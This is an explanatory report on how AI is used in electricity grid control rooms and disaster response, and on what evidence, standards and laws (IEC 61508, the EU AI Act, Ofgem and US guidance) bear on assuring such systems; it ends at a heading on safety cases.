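# Assuring AI that runs energy systems and coordinates disaster response

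## How AI is used to run power systems and to respond to disasters

Electricity grid operators and emergency services use artificial intelligence (AI) to support decisions with physical consequences. On the grid, machine-learning models, which learn patterns from past data instead of following hand-written rules, forecast demand and flag faulty records. Newer tools use large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, to advise the engineers who plan and run the network. In disaster response, researchers and relief organisations have used similar software to sort messages from the public, assess damage and draft plans.

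An error in an AI system that runs a power system or coordinates disaster response can cut off electricity or send help to the wrong place. The organisation that uses it therefore needs assurance, which is evidence produced and communicated to show that the system meets stated criteria, such as safety, in actual use. How much evidence is enough depends heavily on what the system can do without a person's agreement and on its physical setting.

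### The work of a grid control room

Power lines store almost no energy, so generators and batteries have to supply, second by second, what customers draw plus what the network loses as heat. The frequency of the grid (60 hertz in North America, 50 in Europe) falls when demand exceeds supply and rises when supply exceeds demand. Control-room staff schedule power stations from forecasts a day or more ahead, then correct their output every few minutes as actual demand and wind become known. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which manages about 90% of the Texas load, does this with some 1,250 generating units for more than 27 million customers, according to its review of current and possible uses of AI, *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025).

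A grid can be in balance overall while one of its lines carries too much. Power divides among parallel lines according to physics, and operators cannot send it down a line of their choice. On a line with negligible losses the flow is

P = (V₁V₂ / X) · sin(δ₁ − δ₂)

where V₁ and V₂ are the voltages at the two ends, X is the line's reactance (its opposition to alternating current), and δ₁ − δ₂ is the difference in phase between the two voltages. To relieve an overloaded line, operators work on these quantities indirectly: they raise output at one power station, lower it at another, or switch equipment in or out. They also have to hold voltages within a band, because a voltage that sinks too far can drag its neighbours down with it. The program that predicts the effect of all this is a power-flow solver. Given the network, the generation and the demand, it solves equations of this kind for every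 node at once.

Operators also prepare for failures by following the N-1 rule, which requires a grid to stay within its limits after the loss of any single major component. Suppose two identical lines, each able to carry 500 megawatts, together bring 600 megawatts into a city. Each carries 300, well within its limit, but if one fails, the other has to carry all 600 and overloads. The rule therefore caps the delivery at 500 megawatts, or a little more where the operator permits short overloads, and a power station inside the city has to supply the rest. Operators routinely check for such problems with contingency analysis, in which software removes one component at a time from a model of the grid and runs the solver again.

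Load shedding, the deliberate disconnection of some customers to keep the rest of the grid running, is the last resort when supply or transmission runs short. Control room operators can order it, usually by telling local network companies to disconnect areas in turn. Relays also shed load automatically when the grid's frequency falls below a set threshold.

### From warning to restoration

Disaster response has four stages. First, forecasters estimate where a flood, fire or storm will strike, and officials decide whom to warn and whom to move. After the event, responders assess the damage from emergency calls, social media, aerial images and visits on foot. Their information is always incomplete, and people in the worst-hit district may be unable to call or post because its phone masts are down. Coordinators then allocate crews, vehicles and supplies, of which there are never enough. Restoration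 comes last and takes longest, as engineers reconnect power, water and communications and officials find housing for the displaced.

Errors in each task carry over to the next. If the damage map is wrong, even an optimal allocation will send crews to the wrong streets. Disaster response and the grid also depend on each other, since hospitals and water pumps need electricity and line crews need open roads. ERCOT lists predicting restoration times and ranking repairs among the jobs that language models might one day do during outages.

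### Four degrees of autonomy

AI systems in both fields can be grouped by how independently they act. Some only forecast, estimating tomorrow's electricity demand, for example, or which buildings have collapsed. Some recommend an action but do nothing until a person agrees. Some act unless a person stops them, and others act alone, before anyone could intervene.

Power grids have used automation that is not AI at the upper end of this scale for decades. *Artificial Intelligence for the Power Grid*, a page by the US National Laboratory of the Rockies, notes that many parts of the grid respond to disturbances without immediate human intervention, for instance when a surge of current triggers a protection device, which acts alone. The dispatch software in Texas is a fair example of a system that acts unless stopped. This conventional optimisation program, also not AI, calculates every few minutes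 how much each generator should produce at least cost within the network's limits, and the targets go out without an operator approving each one.

ERCOT found that most pricing anomalies in its real-time market came from erroneous data fed into the dispatch software, and that some of these problems could go unnoticed for more than six months under its existing rule-based checks. An operator's power to stop an automated process offers little protection against errors the operator cannot see.

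A system's position on the scale depends on how it is used, not on its software. A demand forecast is only a forecast when an engineer reads it on a screen, but it becomes part of a system that acts when another program uses it to set the reserve of standby power without anyone checking.

### Forecasts and advice on the grid

As of August 2025, ERCOT describes using two machine-learning tools, both of them forecasters. One predicts the charge left in the grid's batteries, in total and for each battery. The other predicts the demand of large flexible loads, which are big customers that can change their consumption quickly. Both update every hour and forecast two hours ahead in five-minute steps, and a day and a week ahead in hourly steps. The tool averages predictions from seven different models, and for some extreme weather ERCOT adds a forecast from a separate neural network. The results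 appear in a web tool that staff use to identify and analyse problems.

The same document is inconsistent about market anomaly detection, which it introduces as already deployed but describes a page later as still under development, with promising early results. Language models that would recommend actions to operators in an emergency, including load shedding, are only proposed. ERCOT acknowledges that these models have little training data from the field, no safety guardrails, no grounding in physical principles, and outputs too variable for critical uses.

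California has gone further and is testing AI that recommends next steps. *Exploring AI to support smarter grid management*, by Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan of the California Independent System Operator (CAISO), describes a pilot there with software from the company OATI. The software checks requests to take power stations and lines out of service for maintenance. A line under repair already weakens the grid, and if the record of it is wrong, every later contingency analysis uses an incorrect model of the network. In the pilot, language-model agents look for anomalies in new requests, extract which paths or areas an outage affects, and suggest next steps based on operating procedures and similar past cases. To limit invented answers, the system retrieves documents before it replies and cites them. Operators make the final decision. Latitude Media's *Under the hood of CAISO's AI outage management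 pilot* adds that each agent has one narrow purpose, so the team could test it separately before testing the agents in parallel and integrating them step by step.

By mid-2026 this system had moved into production, according to its vendor. In *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations*, Khuhro, a senior vice-president of OATI, which sells the product, reports on a conference panel where Gopinathan presented CAISO's results. The western area that CAISO oversees receives more than 500 new generation outage requests and 200 transmission requests a day, and about 3,000 outages are active at any time. Each night, the agents now process the next day's 500-plus requests in under eight minutes. One group is called "autonomous agents" because a trigger starts them, rather than a user's question. They analyse, monitor and advise, but human reviewers still make the decisions.

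These figures measure speed, but Khuhro gives no rate of missed problems, the measure that matters most for safety. When an audience member asked how to test for misses, the panel recommended benchmarking against classical methods, validating each use separately and keeping people as a second line of defence. This advice is sensible, but it does not establish how often problems are missed.

Public money is funding research on the next generation of such tools. On July 22, 2026, the U.S. Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026) named 278 projects in a programme to speed up research with AI; the department still had to negotiate the awards and could withdraw any of them. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's *Genesis Mission Awards to Accelerate AI Integration Across PNNL Science Mission* (2026) describes one of the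 projects, which concerns decisions in power-system planning and operation. This phase pays for research workflows, not control-room software. Brookhaven National Laboratory's *Brookhaven Lab to Lead $14M AI Project for Nation's Electric Grid* describes a later award, which funds three years of work on a model for planners who must connect large new loads. The project aims to simulate a billion scenarios in 24 hours, or about 11,600 a second, so people could check only a sample.

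### Agents that call power-flow solvers

A forecasting model such as the Texas battery tool performs one fixed task, turning measurements into a number. Engineers can compare that number with what actually happened an hour later and keep a running record of the error. A language-model agent instead receives a request in ordinary language, chooses a series of steps, runs other programs, reads their output and chooses what to do next. Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems*, describe this as a loop of observing, reasoning, acting and updating memory. They warn that errors can accumulate from one pass to the next and that some actions are irreversible. As a rough example, if each of ten steps is right 98% of the time and the errors are independent, the whole chain is right about 82% of the time (0.98¹⁰), unless a later step catches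 an earlier mistake.

Language models are unreliable at calculation, so designers leave it to the solver. Khuhro describes a design from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in which the agent follows the steps a human operator would take. It checks for overloaded lines and voltages out of range, identifies the paths power could take, checks what the generators can still contribute, and chooses an action. It then reruns the contingency analysis with that action in place to see whether the action would itself break the N-1 rule.

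Argonne National Laboratory's *GridMind* follows the same division of labour. One agent handles scheduling, for example, while another uses a hurricane forecast to work out which equipment might fail and how the outages could spread. Researchers tested the system with several language models on standard grid models, not a live grid, and Argonne reports consistently correct results. Kibaek Kim, a mathematician on the project, said that all numerical results and recommendations come from tested tools and that the system verifies them before showing them to the user.

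This deals with invented numbers, but it does less to prevent errors in choosing what to calculate, which the language model still does. A solver returns an exact answer for whatever network it receives, including yesterday's network or one from which the agent has omitted a line under repair. The Pacific Northwest researchers said on the panel that language models make up data classes, sometimes write queries in the wrong language, and give invalid answers when the data is stale.

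Much of the remaining work is still at the demonstration stage. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a research body for the electricity industry, showed two assistants in a March 2026 webinar (EPRI, 2026). aLLarMa, which anyone can test, answers plain-English questions about grid alarms. It recently began to offer basic suggested actions, which moves it from the lowest step of the scale to the next. Raphson writes a scope of work for an engineer to approve, then creates a swarm of agents to run the simulations. EPRI says the guardrails in aLLarMa "eliminate hallucinations", but until someone publishes error rates, this is better read as a design goal.

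Some researchers also replace the solver itself. NLR is developing surrogate models, which learn from many detailed simulations to quickly estimate the outcome of a new one. These models can screen far more scenarios, but they have an approximation error that a solver does not. The laboratory keeps detailed simulation and human review as part of the validation.

### AI in disaster response

The disaster literature, by contrast, describes many prototypes and has fewer accounts of daily use by operators. *Human-AI Use Patterns for Decision-Making in Disaster Scenarios* (Domfeh and Dancy, 2025) reviews 51 peer-reviewed studies of people working with AI before, during and after disasters. The uses span all three stages and include models that predict floods and landslides, damage assessment from aerial images, drones that listen for screams, and a classifier that allocates temporary housing.

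One of the better-documented cases is AIDR, a platform that sorts social-media posts in a crisis. Volunteers label a small number of posts as relevant or not, and a model learns from those labels to sort the rest. The volunteers then label more posts so that the model keeps up as the event changes. In the response to the 2013 earthquake in Pakistan, the model reached an AUC of 80%, which means it would rank a random relevant post above a random irrelevant one four times in five. That is useful for a team with a large volume of messages to sort, but far too unreliable to decide alone who gets help. AIDR also depends on a steady supply of volunteers, who get tired as they work.

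DisasterResponseGPT, which Goecks and Waytowich introduced in 2023, is one of the systems that recommend. It uses a language model, given official response guidelines, to draft several plans within seconds for a person to validate. Another system in the review helps a human supervisor reassign tasks among several robots when communications are slow or partial. Two uses higher up the scale are described as research ideas. Papaioannou and colleagues proposed a planning architecture that would let autonomous agents make decisions in a changing disaster, and ERCOT lists real-time control of frequency and voltage by reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) as a possible use in the power industry.

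| System | Degree of autonomy | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Texas battery and flexible-load forecasts | Forecasts | In use, August 2025 |
| Texas price-anomaly detector | Forecasts (flags likely errors) | In development, August 2025 |
| California maintenance-request agents | Recommends | Pilot in 2025; in production in 2026, by the vendor's account |
| aLLarMa alarm assistant | Forecasts, with first recommendations | Open for testing, March 2026 |
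| GridMind | Recommends | Trials on standard grid models |
| AIDR | Forecasts (sorts messages) | Applied after the 2013 Pakistan earthquake |
| DisasterResponseGPT | Recommends | Research prototype, 2023 |
| Planner by Papaioannou and colleagues | Acts alone | Research proposal |

Domfeh and Dancy conclude that such systems still need rigorous evaluation in real conditions. Many of the results they cite come from data sets assembled after the event, when the right answers were already known.

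### Five principles

Organisations that write about responsible AI in these fields draw on overlapping lists. Five principles cover most of the ground:

- Safety: the system keeps the risk of harm to people, property and supply acceptably low, even when its inputs are wrong.
- Human oversight: people have the authority, the information and the time to stop or change what the system does.
- Accountability: an identified person or body explains the outcome and bears its consequences.
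- Fairness: no group carries more of the power cuts, or waits longer for rescue, without a reason that would stand up in public.
- Transparency: operators, investigators and the people affected can find out what the system did, on what data, and why.

T&D World's *EPRI Launches AI Risk Assessment Initiative for Electric Utilities* describes SAFERai.power, a project in which more than 25 organisations, including several grid operators and the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, are to develop common methods for judging whether an AI tool is ready for operations. The project's priorities are safety, accountability, fairness, explainability and reliability. Al-Refai and colleagues list safety, robustness, transparency, accountability, and privacy with security. Neither list has a separate heading for human oversight, though Al-Refai and colleagues include the means of human override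 under accountability. Governments tend to put human oversight first. Hindustan Times' *Govt looking at AI to improve grid management, enable predictive maintenance* reports that India's renewable energy minister, Pralhad Joshi, told a conference on AI in the power sector that human oversight and accountability must stay central to critical grid operations.

Al-Refai and colleagues also leave out fairness, which is understandable in an engineering survey that covers supercomputers and communication networks. The omission would be serious in disaster work, where systems such as the housing classifier in Domfeh and Dancy's review use socio-demographic data to assign people to housing.

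### Why these settings are hard

When a large power station fails, the grid's frequency begins to fall at roughly f₀ · ΔP / 2H, where f₀ is the normal frequency, ΔP is the lost power as a share of the generating capacity online, and H is the inertia constant, the number of seconds for which the energy in the spinning machines could supply their full output. If a 60-hertz grid with H of 4 seconds loses 5% of its generation, the frequency starts falling at 0.375 hertz per second. At that rate, it would reach a load-shedding threshold of 59.3 hertz in just under two seconds. In practice, other generators and batteries slow the fall, but they also respond automatically. Control-room staff cannot approve actions that quickly, so people have to exercise any control beforehand, through the equipment's settings and limits.

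Failures can also spread across the grid. If a line overloads and its protection disconnects it, the power shifts immediately to neighbouring lines, which may then overload too. A slightly wrong recommendation for one line can therefore cause a regional blackout.

The most important events are rare, which makes models harder to train and test. A model learns little about a once-in-fifty-years storm from ten years of records, and a high accuracy figure can be misleading. Domfeh and Dancy cite a review that found accuracies as high as 99% for wildfire detection. Suppose one image in 10,000 shows a fire, and a detector catches 99% of fires but also flags 1% of images without one. It would raise about a hundred false alarms for each real fire, and a tired duty officer would soon stop checking them.

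Finally, power grids and disaster responses have to keep running while a faulty AI is repaired. If a control room switches off its AI during a heatwave, demand keeps rising, and somebody has to take over immediately with whatever information they have. Time pressure also makes people worse at judging an AI's proposals. In experiments by Rastogi and colleagues, which Domfeh and Dancy summarise, participants who saw an incorrect AI prediction disagreed with it 48% of the time when they had ten seconds and 67% of the time when they had twenty-five.

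## What counts as assurance, and which systems must have it

The energy industry has no agreed definition of AI assurance. Ofgem, the energy regulator for Great Britain, acknowledged this in June 2026 when it asked companies how they show that their AI works. Its *AI assurance* (2026) uses the working description "measuring, evaluating and communicating whether an AI system meets relevant criteria". The criteria can come from regulation, technical standards, ethical guidelines or an organisation's own values. The evidence has to cover how the system performs in practice, and whoever makes decisions about the system has to receive it in a form they can use.

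Several related activities, such as testing, can be mistaken for assurance. Suppose a company forecasts electricity demand with a learned model, and testing shows that the forecast missed actual demand by 2% on average over the past year. If demand is 40,000 megawatts, a 2% error is 800 megawatts, roughly the output of a large power station. Assurance also has to address two things the test does not establish. One is whether the operator can tolerate such an error, which depends on how much standby power it holds. The other is whether the error will stay at 2% in a cold spell worse than any in the test year.

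Compliance means meeting a rule, so it helps only as far as the rule covers what can go wrong. Certification is an outside body's statement that something met a standard when the body examined it, and it often applies to the organisation rather than its AI systems. ISO/IEC 42001, one of the standards on Ofgem's list, covers how a company manages AI, so a company could hold the certificate and still run a poor forecasting model.

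Governance is the set of roles, policies and committees through which an organisation decides what its AI may do. Ofgem considers it essential but warns that governance and risk frameworks may not give enough confidence about performance in practice. Chartered IIA's *Ofgem AI Assurance Call for Input*, a reply from the professional body for internal auditors in the UK and Ireland, describes internal auditors' work as independent, risk-based assurance and advice for boards and senior managers. But an auditor can confirm that a committee reviews a forecasting system every quarter without knowing whether the system forecasts accurately.

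### How much evidence is enough

Ofgem consulted on draft AI guidance between December 2024 and February 2025 (*AI in the energy sector guidance consultation*, 2024) and first published the guidance in May 2025. The guidance sets out good practice in governance, risk management and staff competence, and supplements the existing rules for energy companies. In the 2026 call for input, Ofgem then asked what evidence would show that companies achieve the intended outcomes.

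Ofgem lists five possible gaps, based on early conversations with the industry. Companies differ widely in how mature their AI governance and assurance are, and in how well they check their data. They have few ways to monitor an AI system's performance in real time. They struggle to fit AI into existing safety and operational frameworks, and they have no shared understanding of what counts as sufficient evidence.

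The most serious of these gaps is the lack of agreement about what evidence is sufficient, because it makes the others hard to close. A company cannot tell how much monitoring to buy if nobody can say what the monitoring has to prove. Suppose one supplier reports its forecaster's average error over a year and another reports its largest error on the twenty coldest evenings. A buyer cannot compare the two figures, and the supplier with the more relevant one may look worse.

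Ofgem wants evidence to cover the whole system's behaviour, its integration with operational controls and its performance in real conditions, as well as the model itself. It says the work should run from design through testing, deployment and monitoring to periodic review, with effort proportionate to the risk. Ofgem's *AI technical sandbox consultation decision* (2026) reports that respondents to a separate consultation, on a controlled environment for trying out AI, wanted more rigorous requirements where AI affects critical national infrastructure. Neither document gives a number or a pass mark.

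The call creates no new legal or regulatory duties. It closed on 12 August 2026, and Ofgem planned to review the replies and publish an outcome in the autumn, but it appears not to have done so by early October. If the case for guidance on assurance is strong, a formal consultation would begin in early 2027, so British energy companies are unlikely to have official guidance on what counts as good evidence before then.

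Ofgem's *AI Reg Lab* (2026) describes more concretely the evidence an operator might need. In February 2026 an energy company and its innovation partner brought a pilot to a session with Ofgem staff and independent experts. The pilot used generative AI to classify old equipment records, fill in missing information (partly with synthetic data), and arrange the results into a structured model of the company's assets. The company wanted to eventually use this model to predict when equipment would need maintenance.

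Participants saw how that system could lead to a safety-critical error, even though it operates no switches. Suppose a transformer's installation date is missing and the AI infers 1998, when the true date is 1978. If the record does not mark the date as an inference, a maintenance engineer will treat it as fact and may leave an old transformer in service too long. The participants therefore wanted a clear distinction between authoritative data and AI inferences, with confidence levels and a log of what the system changed and why. They also wanted proof that the system works across different types of equipment and with incomplete data. These are participants' views, and Ofgem stresses that taking part does not imply its authorisation or endorsement.

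### Safety integrity levels and learned models

Engineers have a much more exact tradition for automatic protection that does not use AI. Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on a control or protection system acting correctly when it has to. Its basic standard is the International Electrotechnical Commission's IEC 61508, which several industries, including process plants and car manufacturing, have adapted to their own equipment.

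Engineers first identify a hazard, a state of the system that can lead to harm, such as an overloaded line. They estimate how often it would arise and how serious the consequences would be, then decide how far they must reduce the risk. They assign the reduction to a safety function, for example disconnecting the line within a set time once its current passes a limit. The required reduction determines the function's safety integrity level, from 1 to 4. The target for dangerous failures is a probability each time the function has to act if that is no more than once a year, and a rate per hour if it acts more often or continuously.

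| Safety integrity level | Probability of dangerous failure per demand | Dangerous failures per hour, for frequent or continuous use | Failure-free trials needed to show the per-demand target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | about 30 |
| 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | about 300 |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | about 3,000 |
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | about 30,000 |

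The last column is a calculation and not part of the standard. If a system fails with probability p, it passes n independent trials in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the true failure probability is below p, a tester needs about 3/p trials without a failure, enough to bring (1 − p)ⁿ below 0.05. The column uses the upper end of each range. The trials also have to resemble the demands the system will meet in service, including the unusual ones. This method is impractical for continuous use, because showing fewer than 10⁻⁷ failures per hour would take some 30 million hours without a failure, or about 3,400 years.

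Engineers rarely have to prove software this way. The numerical targets apply mainly to random hardware failures, such as a worn relay contact, for which manufacturers have records. Software faults are design mistakes that exist from the start, rather than the result of wear. To address them, the standard calls for written requirements, code that developers can trace to those requirements, and reviews and tests that become stricter at each level.

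Learned models fit this scheme badly because the rules they follow come from training rather than from an engineer. A reviewer can inspect every number inside a neural network without finding out what it will do in an ice storm. The preprint *Safety Assurance of AI-Enabled Power Cyber-Physical Systems* similarly contrasts the deterministic rules, redundancy and contingency analysis of conventional grid safety with models whose decision boundaries come from data.

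Testing is also less informative for a neural network than for a simple relay. A relay that trips at 59.3 and 59.2 hertz will also trip at 59.0, but a neural network can produce different outputs from two almost identical inputs. Retraining can change the network's behaviour across all inputs, so the old test results no longer cover the new version. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508's software part lists AI for fault correction as not recommended at safety integrity levels 2 to 4.

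AI can still be used in equipment that has a safety function. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a technical report from the two main international standards bodies, covers three arrangements: AI carries out the safety function, engineers use AI to design a safety function, or a conventional safety function protects equipment that AI controls. The third is the easiest to fit into existing practice because the safety claim rests on a part that engineers already know how to assess.

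A technical report contains information but no requirements. The requirements are to come in a specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440, for use alongside existing functional-safety standards. DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, a catalogue entry from the German standards institute, still listed the first part as a project in May 2026. Comments on a committee draft of the third part, which contains examples, closed on 11 April 2026, according to a catalogue entry for the ISO/IEC project. Until the work is complete, a company that wants to put a learned model inside a safety function has to build much of the safety argument itself.

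### What EU law treats as high-risk

The European Union has made some of this evidence compulsory through its AI Act, which has been in force since August 2024 and places its main duties on "high-risk" systems. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describes two ways an AI system can qualify as high-risk. The first is to be a product, or a safety component of a product, that needs a third-party conformity assessment under EU product law. The second is to have a use listed in Annex III of the Act, which covers most of the systems relevant to grids and emergency services.

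AI on the electricity grid is on the high-risk list only if it is intended as a safety component in managing or operating the electricity supply. The same entry covers water, gas, heating, road traffic and critical digital infrastructure. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* explains that these systems are listed because their failure could endanger lives and health and cause appreciable social and economic disruption. On a plain reading, the supply of water does not include flood defences, so AI that operates a flood barrier would have to qualify as high-risk some other way, which is strange given the harm the barrier is meant to prevent.

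Which systems must have assurance depends largely on the meaning of "safety component". The original definition covered a component that fulfils a safety function, or one whose failure endangers people or property. A recital of the Act adds that safety components of critical infrastructure directly protect that infrastructure, or people and property, but are not necessary for the system to function. A fire alarm in a data centre is an example.

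Lawmakers then narrowed the definition. Under a recital in the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), AI fulfils a safety function when its provider, the Act's term for the developer, intends it to prevent or mitigate risks to health, safety or property. AI meant solely for performance optimisation, service efficiency, automation or convenience does not qualify. *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, calls the entry for infrastructure a narrow gateway because a system must meet several conditions at once under the draft guidelines.

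This approach appeals to developers because they can tell from their own purpose whether the duties apply. Its weakness is that, on the grid, programs sold to save money work on the same lines and generators as programs sold to prevent blackouts, and a bad output from either can overload a line. Guidelines, and eventually judges, will have to settle how far the old test of whether failure endangers people brings in such systems. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026) notes that it is not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

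The test is simpler for emergency services, because nobody has to show that the software is a safety component. Annex III includes AI intended to evaluate and classify emergency calls, to dispatch police, firefighters or medical aid, to set priorities for dispatching them, or to triage emergency patients. AI that does only a narrow procedural or preparatory task and poses no significant risk is exempt. This exemption might cover a program that transcribes calls, but a program that ranks them is much harder to exempt. A tool such as AIDR, which sorts social-media posts, falls between the two, and would come closer to the listed uses if its ranking determined where crews went.

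The developer of a high-risk system must manage risks throughout the system's life, control the quality of training data, keep technical documentation, and build in automatic logging and a way for people to oversee the system. The system must also be appropriately accurate, robust and secure against cyberattacks. For the grid and emergency uses in Annex III, the developer checks conformity without an outside certifier. The deployer, the organisation that uses the system, must follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor its operation and keep logs for at least six months. Public bodies that deploy emergency-call systems must also assess the effect on fundamental rights, though deployers of safety components in critical infrastructure don't have to.

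These duties were due to apply in August 2026. The European Parliament gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, including those in Annex III, and 2 August 2028 for AI embedded in regulated products. The amending regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to ERTICO's *Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force*. Lawmakers postponed the duties largely because the technical standards were late. The EU had set the obligation before anyone had settled in detail what would satisfy it, which is close to the problem Ofgem describes.

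### A forecaster, a topology recommender and a load-shedding controller

*Being Accountable is Smart*, a 2024 study of AI services on the grid, sorts them by how directly they affect its operation. It places voltage and frequency control in the group with a direct effect. Demand response (paying or prompting customers to shift their use) makes operation more effective but is not strictly necessary, and consumption analysis and billing have no direct effect. This ordering is sensible, but it works less well for a load forecaster, whose effect depends on who or what uses its forecast.

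If an engineer reads the forecast beside two others, a sensible criterion might be that its average error is no worse than theirs. But large underestimates matter much more than the average error if a program uses the forecast to set the reserve of standby power. If the operator holds 1,500 megawatts of reserve for forecast errors, the useful evidence is how often demand exceeded the forecast by more than that amount, counted separately for heatwaves, cold spells and holidays. The company can collect this evidence easily by comparing each hour's actual demand with the earlier forecast. Under the EU's narrowed test, though, a forecaster sold to improve scheduling would probably fall outside the high-risk class in either use. The operator would still need assurance, but the Act would not specifically require it.

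A topology recommender proposes changes to how the grid is connected. In many substations, operators can attach each line to one of two metal busbars, and separating the bars sends power along different routes. Operators can sometimes relieve an overload this way without paying a power station to change its output. A substation with six connections has 32 distinct arrangements (2⁶, halved because swapping the two bars changes nothing). Ten such substations together have 32¹⁰, or about 10¹⁵. Checking them all at a million a second would take almost 36 years, so operators might want a learned model to suggest a few good ones.

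Here a conventional solver can check every suggestion before an operator sees it. The checks would include whether the final arrangement meets the N-1 rule and whether the network stays within limits at each switching step. The developer can replay past congestion and count how many suggestions fail these checks and how often the model misses a remedy that operators found. Since the solver cannot correct wrong data about the network, the evidence must also include tests with stale measurements and missing outage records. The product's legal class under EU law is unsettled, and could depend on whether the developer describes it as cheaper congestion management or as prevention of overloads, even if the code were identical.

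An automatic load-shedding controller is a clearer case. Suppose a large power station fails and, within a fraction of a second, a learned model selects which districts to disconnect to stop the frequency from falling. The model's purpose is to prevent a wider collapse, so it looks like a safety component, and a high-risk one from December 2027. A conventional relay with a fixed threshold does the same job but would not be AI under the Act, because people wrote all its rules.

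The integrity levels show how hard it would be to assure the learned version from experience. If the grid needs emergency shedding once every two years and the controller fails at most once in a hundred events, it will fail on average no more than once in 200 years. Showing this from real events with 95% confidence would take about 300 successes in a row, or 600 years. The developer therefore has to use simulation, and the main question is how well the simulated disturbances match real ones. Disconnecting customers unnecessarily is also harmful, especially to those who rely on medical equipment at home, so the controller needs a separate target for false activation. Lowering one kind of error will often raise the other.

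### Voluntary guidance in the United States

American grid operators must already follow reliability and cybersecurity standards from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, whether or not their software uses AI. But these standards were not written with learned models in mind. According to a post on Energy Central, a site for people in the power industry, almost all the cybersecurity standards predate generative AI and contain nothing for or against it. This can discourage cautious companies from using AI, because they don't know how an auditor would treat it, and it gives other companies little guidance.

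Federal guidance on AI for privately owned infrastructure is voluntary. The best-known general source is the 2023 AI Risk Management Framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which divides the work into governing, mapping, measuring and managing risk. The American National Standards Institute notes that NIST is developing a version for critical infrastructure, and that no single standard yet covers AI risk assessment from end to end in operational technology, the systems that monitor and control physical equipment. It recommends using the existing frameworks as building blocks.

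In December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the National Security Agency, the FBI and agencies from six other countries published more specific advice, a set of joint principles for AI in operational technology. The agencies advise operators to understand the risks of AI, use it only where there is a good reason, establish governance and testing, and build in oversight and ways to fail safely. They are especially wary of language models and advise against letting them make safety decisions in these environments. Ignoring this advice would not in itself break a federal rule.

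Federal agencies have to follow stricter rules for their own AI. In April 2025, the White House budget office issued Memorandum M-25-21, which defines AI as high-impact when its output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on, for example, safety, rights or critical infrastructure. The memorandum presumes that AI is high-impact when it is used for safety-critical functions of electricity grids, dams and emergency services. Agencies must test high-impact AI before deployment, assess its impact, monitor it, train its operators and provide human oversight with a suitable fail-safe. They had a year to comply, after which they must stop using any non-compliant system unless they obtain a waiver.

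Whether a system must meet these conditions depends more on who owns it than on how dangerous it is. The Bonneville Power Administration, a federal agency that runs transmission lines in the Pacific Northwest, would have to meet them for a high-impact load-shedding controller. A private company using the same controller on neighbouring lines would not, although state law can add duties. Montana's does so for AI that controls critical infrastructure.

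National laboratories and industry bodies are trying to make the voluntary material easier to use. Idaho National Laboratory's *Welcome to COGNITO* introduces a five-step self-guide for grid operators to assess their readiness, choose uses based on consequences and the technology's maturity, and select engineering controls. The laboratory's accompanying *Cognito Workbook 2026* (2026) also has a commercial purpose, and opens with the claim that 95% of organisations report little or no measurable return on their AI investments. A good readiness score does not establish that a tool is safe, because a tool can suit a company's needs and still be unsafe.

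EPRI intends the shared tools of its SAFERai.power project to put existing frameworks into practice, so that each company doesn't have to invent its own method. There is no standard for what evidence is sufficient, and the tools could help fill that gap if they lead companies to report the same measures for the same uses. However, a common template can also lead companies to all report the wrong measure.

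### Counting controls and measuring outcomes

One response to the shortage of rules is the Adaptive AI Governance Framework for the Electric Sector (AAIGF-E), a checklist of 111 controls in 11 risk domains. Each control is a policy, procedure or technical measure that an organisation can put in place and an auditor can verify. Rana, in *AI governance and OT security for critical infrastructure*, lists the framework as an April 2026 preprint and presents it as an addition to the North American cybersecurity standards. Rana, an independent researcher who also offers advisory services, argues that no mandatory standard governs the integrity of AI models, the detection of drift (a decline in performance as conditions change) or the influence of AI outputs on operators.

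Rana's *Research led AI governance for critical infrastructure* describes 111 controls, covering governance, design, monitoring, response and recovery. Such a broad list is useful because it would remind many companies of controls they had forgotten, and an auditor can check it without being an expert in machine learning. But counting controls doesn't measure how much each one reduces the chance of a blackout. A company with 105 of the 111 may be less safe than one with 80 if the six it lacks are the most important ones.

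Evaluations of frameworks like this tend to examine the framework itself. In Stanfield's *Evaluating Control-Based AI Governance in Cybersecurity GRC Programs*, ten experts reviewed a general framework of 16 controls. Nine confirmed that its structure matched NIST's, and seven found its assignment of controls to established cybersecurity families technically defensible. These findings are evidence that the controls are in sensible categories, but they don't measure whether organisations that adopt the controls have fewer failures.

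An auditor could have confirmed that ERCOT had rule-based data checks, which are not AI, yet some errors went unnoticed for months. Time to detection would be a better measure than whether checks exist. The company can test this by inserting known errors into a copy of its data and recording how many the checks catch and how soon. The same test works for drift in a load forecaster.

Ofgem leans towards this kind of evidence, since it emphasises whether systems demonstrably deliver the intended outcomes as well as whether controls are in place. Frontier Economics' *AI in energy*, a consultancy's reply to Ofgem, looks for a link between general governance principles and the decisions firms make about how each application operates. One such decision is whether the forecaster may set the reserve by itself, and a record of large underestimates is directly relevant to that decision.

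Checklists are easier to defend where outcomes are rare. The load-shedding controller may go years without acting, and a clean record from those years would be almost no evidence that it works. Its owner has to rely on simulations, the quality of the design work, and controls such as access restrictions and change management, and has to explain why together these justify connecting it to the grid.

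## Safety cases: arguing that a system is safe enough

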